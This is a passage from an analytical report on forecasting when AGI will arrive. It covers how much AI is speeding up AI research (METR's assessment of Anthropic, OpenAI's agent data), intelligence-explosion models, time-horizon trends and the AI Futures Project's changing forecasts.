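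However, the rival may slow down once it reaches the point where the leader stopped, because it then has nobody to copy. If it closes the three-month gap as planned but then works at 80% of the leader's former pace, it arrives after 33 months, and the delay is nine months instead of three.

We can't tell from the published lags which is more likely, because they measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, not how long the follower would take to reach the leader's present position after a pause. By Mozilla's figures, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight models. At those rates, open-weight developers would need only about 3.1 months to close a 4.4-month gap if the leaders stopped. If half of their speed came from copying, they would need 6.2 months.

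The delay could also be shorter if the leader's chips and staff move to its rivals. Reflection AI's lease shows that a company can give up or take over a large supply of chips at 90 days' notice, and researchers who disagree with a pause can join a competitor. A leader that stops training new models but keeps its chips and staff would therefore delay AGI for longer than one that closes down and lets its rivals take them.

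## When AI systems speed up the research

In the calculations so far, research sped up only if projects hired more people or bought more chips. By 2026, AI systems were doing part of the research themselves, so each better model could help build the next. Forecasters can't treat the pace of algorithmic progress as fixed, because it now depends on how good the current AI is as well as on the number of people and projects.

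People often call this feedback "recursive self-improvement". Two researchers at the evaluation group METR (2026) pointed out that the term has several meanings. Some people use it for any feedback from AI's abilities to AI research, while others use it only when the feedback makes growth faster than exponential or needs no people. Some feedback clearly exists already, so it is more useful to ask how strong it is.

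### Faster coding is not faster progress

A researcher might spend 40% of the week writing code and the rest choosing ideas, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the same work takes 64% of a week, so the researcher gets about 1.6 times as much done.

New ideas also need experiments, which use computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, multiplying labour by 1.6 makes algorithms improve only about 1.25 times as fast (the square root of 1.6).

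Algorithms are in turn only one part of effective compute, which grew twelvefold a year in the earlier example, fourfold from computing power and threefold from algorithms. If algorithms improve 1.25 times as fast, their yearly gain rises from threefold to 3.9-fold, and effective compute grows about 16-fold a year, which is 11% faster on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold speed-up in coding therefore speeds up overall progress by 11%, because each stage also depends on things that AI has not sped up.

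Published figures for how much AI speeds up coding are a poor guide to when general AI will arrive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast.

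Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a stricter definition of faster research labour. AI provides a fourfold speed-up only if it is as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour that passes, for meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was already that useful.

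### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

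METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

METR's main measurement of Anthropic's progress uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

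The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

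When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a period before late 2025, which would make the later change look bigger. A company that is catching up can accelerate without bringing the first AGI any closer, which is a reason to give the 1.4 considerable weight. That estimate could still be too low for the frontier, since Anthropic's were the only unreleased models to which METR had special access.

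Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that results from the public models alone could reflect a single jump when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate. Newer internal models continued the faster trend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

#### How much of it came from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

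METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It thought other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Another said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but with AI they tried far more ideas. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

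Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR's judgement still deserves more weight than the public benchmark trend alone, because its staff saw this evidence.

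Anthropic's statements show how much wording can matter. In the public version of a report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

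#### What a doubling would require

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up research labour by much more. With the growth rates used above, doubling the pace means effective compute grows 144-fold a year instead of 12-fold. Computing power still contributes a factor of 4, so algorithmic progress has to contribute a factor of 36 instead of 3, which is 3.3 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to become 3.3², or about 11, times as productive.

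Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the same calculation with slightly different growth rates and gets a four- to ninefold gain. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, then raises this to perhaps tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. A tenfold gain is equivalent to every researcher having ten days to work for every calendar day. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would duplicate some of each other's work.

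In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate of ten. The match is weak support, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

### OpenAI's figures

On 18 November, OpenAI published its own estimates of how often its AI coding agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) breaks down the results by how long each task would take a person.

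| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over, so better AI is not the only possible reason for the rise.

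An agent that succeeds at 46% of tasks can save researchers less than 46% of their time, because they must also describe the tasks and check the results. Suppose this takes half an hour for a three-hour task, and the researcher does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At March's 23% success rate, the average time per task is 2.8 hours, so delegation is hardly worthwhile. At October's 46%, it is 2.1 hours, so the researcher works 1.4 times as fast. The benefit can therefore go from slight to substantial in seven months. The real gain could be larger, because a failed attempt may still be useful and most researchers at OpenAI run several agents at once.

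OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If someone values 60% of their team with agents as much as the full team without them, the agents are worth a 1.7-fold increase in staff to that person, far below Anthropic's twelvefold. Part of the difference may be that people are reluctant to give up colleagues, even hypothetically, but the two surveys can't both be good measures of the same effect.

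The agents seem to help less with choosing what to study. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' judgement. In the sample OpenAI examined, people supplied the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers said Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights about pretraining.

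In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that overall progress would probably be slower than the growth in its measures of coding and experiments.

### When the feedback sustains itself

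A one-off doubling of the research pace would make AGI arrive sooner, but progress would not necessarily keep getting faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, examines whether progress would keep accelerating if AI could do all AI research and the supply of chips never grew.

More efficient software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If efficiency doubles, twice as many can work on the next doubling. But that doubling needs more research than the last, because the easiest improvements are gone. If it needs less than twice as much, it arrives sooner and progress keeps accelerating, which happens when λ is greater than β in the research function. If it needs more than twice as much, each doubling takes longer and the acceleration fades.

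In this table, the first doubling takes six months and the AI researchers never duplicate each other's work. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.5 months | 1.9 years |
| 1.8 times | 5.4 months | 3.3 years |
| 2 times | 6 months | 5 years |
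| 2.2 times | 6.6 months | 8 years |
| 3 times | 9 months | 57 years |

Small differences near the threshold matter little at first. The rows for 1.8 and 2.2 differ by just over a month at the second doubling, so it would be hard to tell the two cases apart using early data. Duplicated work slows the feedback without changing the threshold. With λ at 0.4, the time in the first row rises from 1.9 years to 3.1.

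Forethought estimates that AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months. This is a compromise between two estimates. The first is that training efficiency doubles every eight months, which leaves out later improvements to finished models. The second is that the cost of running models halves about every four months, which is partly due to cheaper hardware. Forethought concludes that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, so the feedback could overcome the increasing difficulty.

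The staff figures that Cunningham and colleagues quote allow a rough check. If software doubles twice a year and staff numbers grow two- to threefold in the same time, each doubling has needed about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many people as the last, which is below the threshold of two. With Tadepalli's slower estimate of 2.5-fold progress a year, the range is 1.7 to 2.3, which includes two. The result therefore depends on the same uncertain measurements of algorithmic progress as any other forecast.

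### Computing power for experiments

The check uses staff numbers and leaves out computing power, the other input to research. Companies' computing power grew quickly in those years, so some of the progress attributed to staff must have come from the extra experiments it allowed.

How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. The next table shows how much research gets done when labour becomes 10 or 1,000 times as productive but computing power stays the same. It assumes that labour and computing power start out equally important. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

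| How easily labour replaces computing power | Research with 10 times the labour | Research with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1× | 1× |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 3.2× | 32× |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.3× | 266× |

If labour is a poor substitute, research can never go more than twice as fast, however many AI researchers there are. Cotra's calculation assumes the moderate case.

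Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour can replace computing power fairly easily in the basic version of their model, but not in the version that accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. The data cover too few companies and years to show which version is right.

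METR's result provides some evidence about σ. If σ is 0.5, algorithms could improve at most twice as fast as before, or ninefold a year instead of threefold. Effective compute would then grow 36-fold a year instead of 12-fold, which is 1.4 times the old pace. If AI alone has raised Anthropic's pace to 1.7 times, labour must be a better substitute than a σ of 0.5 implies. But if the true figure for the frontier is 1.4, a σ of 0.5 is just about possible. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the benchmark index rises in step with effective compute.

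Forethought's condition is also harder to meet when both people and chips count as inputs. If the two matter equally and computing power has grown fourfold a year, each doubling of software has needed about 1.7 to 1.9 times as much combined effort as the one before. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips multiplies combined effort by only 1.4, so the acceleration would fade.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute that each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, combined effort also doubles, and the condition holds again, though narrowly. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of some algorithms appear only at large scale. Researchers can't shrink those experiments without losing the result they need, so the number of experiments would probably grow more slowly than efficiency.

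It is also artificial to assume that the number of chips stays fixed. Companies are still buying more, so research could keep speeding up for years even if software improvements alone could not sustain the feedback loop.

### Training time and harder ideas

Some steps in AI development have to happen in order. Suppose a new generation of AI takes twelve months to develop, nine for research and three for the main training run. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle falls to 3.9 months. However fast the research gets, the cycle can't be shorter than the three-month training run.

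Developers could also shorten the training run. On the same chips, a one-month run uses a third of the computation of a three-month run, a loss that about a year of algorithmic progress used to make up for. The shorter run could be worthwhile if algorithms were improving much faster than before. Companies can also improve a model in post-training without repeating the main run. Forethought therefore expects training time to slow the feedback but not necessarily stop it.

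The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that the growth could last, because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad also warns against extrapolating from a period of rapid growth. In a famous 1960 model that extrapolated the growth of world population, the population became infinite in 2026.

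The first row of the feedback table has the same flaw. If each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Something must stop the process before then, and the model doesn't show what.

Thorstad's main example from computing, the 18-fold growth in chip research that Bloom and colleagues found, is less helpful to the sceptical case. Chip density doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, so research doubled about four times while density doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of density needed only about 15% more research than the last, far below the threshold. By contrast, Erdil and colleagues estimate that each doubling of American productivity needs about eight times as much research as the last. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so that alone doesn't show whether AI research would accelerate.

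Thorstad places the burden of proof on those who predict that progress will keep accelerating until machines are far more intelligent than humans. That is reasonable for such a large claim, but forecasting the first AGI requires a much weaker one. AI that could do all AI research would already be close to AGI, so most of the feedback in Forethought's model would come around or after the arrival date. Before then, partial automation matters most, and METR's assessment measured it.

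### The effect on a forecast

This acceleration could shorten the wait for AGI. In the earlier example, where AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, the wait was 2.8 years without this acceleration.

| Pace of overall progress compared with the old rate | Wait |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 2.5 years |
| 1.4 times | 2.0 years |
| 1.9 times | 1.5 years |
| 2.8 times | 1.0 year |
| 1.9 times for one year, then back to the old rate | 1.9 years |
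| 1.9 times now, and doubling every year | 1.0 year |

A forecaster who extends a trend measured entirely in 2026 should not apply these factors again, because that trend already includes the help from AI.

The speed-up also shortens the median wait for AGI more than the tail. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which don't include finding an unknown breakthrough. A forecaster might give a 30% chance that AGI needs an idea AI can't help find, and expect a median wait of twenty years for that idea. That forecaster must then give at least a 15% chance that AGI takes more than twenty years, however fast everything else progresses.

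Acceleration inside the leading company could also make the arrival date depend more on that company and less on how many others are trying. If the leader doubles its pace while a follower four months behind keeps to the old one, the lag grows to eight months within a year. The follower might keep up by copying, but it would also need enough chips to run as many AI researchers as the leader.

Outsiders have trouble seeing how fast the leader is moving. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows this question closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Public tests are also becoming less informative. The METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

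The companies have begun to release more information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their computing power. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

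*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, shows the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text. OpenAI had released its own trend the month before. These curves let outsiders compare progress in pretraining across companies for the first time in years, but they leave out the gains from post-training.

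## Turning trends into a date

To get a date from these trends, a forecaster has to choose a scale for measuring progress, decide where the milestone lies on it, and estimate how fast AI is approaching that point. The first detailed models measured progress in computing power. Later ones used the length of the tasks AI can complete. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has relied mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers.

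### Computing power and the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to *train* something like a brain, whereas Moravec had asked how much hardware it takes to *run* one. Her "biological anchors" report considered several answers, from the computation a brain performs during childhood to the computation in the whole of evolution. She then estimated when someone could afford such a training run, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Her median estimate was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). She was forecasting AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, which is not quite the same as AGI.

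Cotra's forecasts of chip prices and spending were fairly close, but her software forecast was much worse because she expected algorithms to become only about 1.3 times as efficient each year. Her main evidence, Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, had found a gain of 1.7 times a year. The usual estimate for language models is now about 3 times a year.

An invented example shows how much the assumed growth rates affect the date. Suppose that in 2020 AGI needed a trillion times the effective compute of the largest training run, and that computing power doubles every year. If software improves by 30% a year, the gap closes in about 2049. If software improves threefold a year, it closes in 2035. If computing power also grows fourfold a year, it closes in 2031.

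Davidson's later "full takeoff model" keeps Cotra's way of estimating the computation AGI needs but lets AI help with the research. It divides work on AI software and chips into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI automates more of them, which makes effective compute grow faster. One important input is how much more effective compute it takes to automate all the tasks than to automate the first 20%. The model gives 2040 with Davidson's original settings. Epoch AI's GATE, which has a similar design, gives 2034 with its median settings.

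The design of Davidson's model has held up better than its inputs, because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than his settings assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Nobody has been able to check the other main input, the amount of computation AGI needs. But an error in that estimate shifts the forecast date less when effective compute grows faster. A thousandfold error moves the date by about seven years if effective compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as in the first case above, but by less than three years at twelvefold growth.

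### Time horizons

By 2025, AI systems could do enough useful work for forecasters to extrapolate their abilities directly. The most influential measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that METR expects the model to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The AI itself usually finishes several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

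METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate if METR has no reliable times. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. A forecast can therefore look very different depending on which horizon it uses.

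METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that release, put the pace at about tenfold a year. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up so much of the companies' computing power that they could no longer expand this training as quickly.

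The slowdown had not happened by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. This rate fits the earlier data, since GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and reaching 40 hours fifteen months later requires a doubling every 3.6 months.

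The table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and extends the trend at the recent pace and at the older one.

| Horizon the milestone requires | Wait if horizons double every 3.6 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 working years | 3.7 years | 7.2 years |

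It is not clear which row to use. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wondered in December 2025 whether automating coding would require an 80% horizon of one month or of 100 years. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% also adds about a year to each row at the recent pace, if the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon.

#### How good are the measurements?

The exact horizons are quite uncertain. METR (2026) said in a March note that its set of about 230 tasks contained none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone could often double or halve a result. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7.

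Improving a model's record can also lower its measured horizon. When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing a few careless failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added much longer tasks.

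The doubling time is more dependable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the recent pace an error of that size moves a forecast by only about four months. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested.

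Each doubling of the time a task takes people may not add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecast based on the speed of progress while models were progressing through the easy range would have been too high for the period afterwards. The rise from two hours to forty lies outside that range, so this problem does not undermine the recent trend.

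#### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks have clear goals, and a computer can score most of them. They also require no background knowledge of a project, so METR compares its human completion times to those of a new employee or a freelancer. Much professional work lacks these features, and METR has found that AI models succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does.

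The November update therefore included some tasks that require judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the METR trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the task lengths estimated from the trend were 33 times as long as those AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If the ratio stayed at 33, AI's performance on real work would lag its performance on the tests by about five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam found that the length of tasks AI could do at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the trend from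 June to October 2026, so the lag was getting longer.

The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam inferred the METR figures from scores on a general index of AI capabilities. But OpenAI's own data also point to a gap, since its agents' 46% success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks suggests a 50% horizon nearer to three hours than to forty. Researchers may give agents unusually awkward tasks, but a forecast for AGI needs to cover those too. Used alone, the METR trend is a much better guide to when AI will do well-specified programming than to when it will do nearly all intellectual work.

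### The curve behind *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which, during 2027, AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent. One of the forecasting models behind it extrapolated time horizons to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. That milestone is somewhat more demanding than the one the group uses now, the Automated Coder, which is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

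Critics objected that one version of the model had a faster-than-exponential curve built in, which gave early dates almost regardless of the starting data. For example, if the next doubling of the horizon takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of five years. The horizon therefore becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting length.

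| Horizon today | Wait for a working year, if each doubling is 10% faster | Wait if every doubling takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 41 months | 66 months |
| 1 minute | 50 months | 101 months |

A starting point sixty times worse delays the result by only nine months on the first curve, compared with almost three years on the second. Measurements of today's AI therefore have little effect on the date, which depends mostly on the assumed 10%.

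The AI Futures Project curves the trend upwards because an AI that could beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. This is a good argument that the trend must bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or how sharp it will be.

Horizons have grown more slowly than the scenario's graph showed, but the graph contained a mistake. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and another reader replied that the graph showed four hours by the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a curve that the model could have produced.

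They also graded the scenario's other numerical predictions. They first estimated that overall progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, then raised the estimate to 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, while scores on a popular programming test and the speed-up of research from AI fell short of the predictions.

### How the AI Futures Model works

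The group replaced its 2025 models with a single one, the AI Futures Model, in December of that year. It calculates progress inside the leading AI company in repeated steps:

1. The user supplies forecasts of the company's computing power and human staff.
2. AI takes over a growing share of the coding. The model combines human and AI labour to find how much coding gets done, and the Automated Coder arrives when AI can do all of it.
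3. AI also improves at what the group calls research taste, which means choosing a direction, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher has the taste of the best human researcher as well as the abilities of an Automated Coder.
4. Coding, computing power for experiments and taste together determine how fast software improves. As in the research function that Jones introduced, each further gain is harder to get than the last.
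5. Software efficiency multiplied by training computation gives effective compute. A higher value makes AI better at coding and taste, and the calculation returns to the second step.

Faster coding soon stops helping much, because the company runs short of chips for experiments. After that, research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, matters more because it gets more out of the same chips. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, estimated that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth about four times as much as one chosen by a typical researcher at the same company.

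Nobody knows the right value for most of these quantities, so the group runs the model many times, each time drawing a value for every uncertain quantity from a range the forecaster considers plausible. The resulting dates form the probability distribution. Each forecaster then adjusts the result for things the model leaves out. Lifland, for example, moves the dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

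With Lifland's median settings, and with horizons growing faster than exponentially, the new model moved the expected arrival of the superhuman coder from the old model's January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of AI's effect on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored that software gains get harder to find, and it had a programming error. Slower expected growth in chips and staff, the need for chips in experiments, and other revised estimates each added about a year.

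The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 with a faster-than-exponential curve and 2034 with an exponential one. The exponential curve gave 2030 if he also assumed that horizons would keep doubling every four months. Users of the model can now choose the curve's shape, which makes the assumption visible but doesn't establish which shape is right.

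### The forecasts move earlier in 2026

The table shows each forecaster's median date for the Automated Coder. Brendan Halstead, another of the model's developers, published his first forecast in August.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

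The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first move mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, a judgement he based on how much one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

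By summer the group wanted a better scale. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) chose "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the excess over 1.

For their simplest version, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the excess of this speedup over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months from August 2026, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

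The next table changes one of the three numbers at a time.

| Change | Wait from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 months |
| Present uplift is 4, as in Anthropic's April survey of its staff | 13 months |
| Present uplift is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | 33 months |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months |
| The excess doubles every 8 months | 34 months |
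| The Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months |

The threshold matters least here, which is this scale's main advantage over time horizons. Its weakness is the data. METR thought its study underestimated the uplift because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff surveys probably overestimate it, though a constant exaggeration would affect the doubling time less than the estimated level of uplift.

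The figure in those surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling every two months. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users of the company's coding agent and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The group lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the model in the second survey was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

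The full model can also estimate where the Automated Coder falls on the scale using time horizons or AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced them.

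The three forecasters ran the same model but reached very different dates. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030. Halstead's 90% date was January 2050, and Lifland's was October 2070.

### The November revision

METR's report on Anthropic came out less than three months later. From its estimates, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

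All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. Before the report, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. That milestone is more demanding than AGI as defined here, so their forecast for AGI should be at least as early.

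They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect on research of each gain in AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
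| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first four methods don't include any further acceleration from AI, so their dates could be too late. But three of them depend on figures from Anthropic or its staff, and all the methods draw on much the same recent burst of progress. If that burst was partly temporary, all the dates would be too early.

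The last method, discarding every run that doesn't match 1.7, treats that figure as certain, even though METR gives a wide range for Anthropic's overall pace. Suppose a forecaster gave a 4% chance to an effect of at least 1.7 before the report, and a report like METR's is five times as likely if the effect is that large as if it is smaller. Bayes' rule then raises the 4% to 17%, or to 45% if the report is twenty times as likely. A forecaster who trusted the August model should therefore have moved only part of the way to February 2027.

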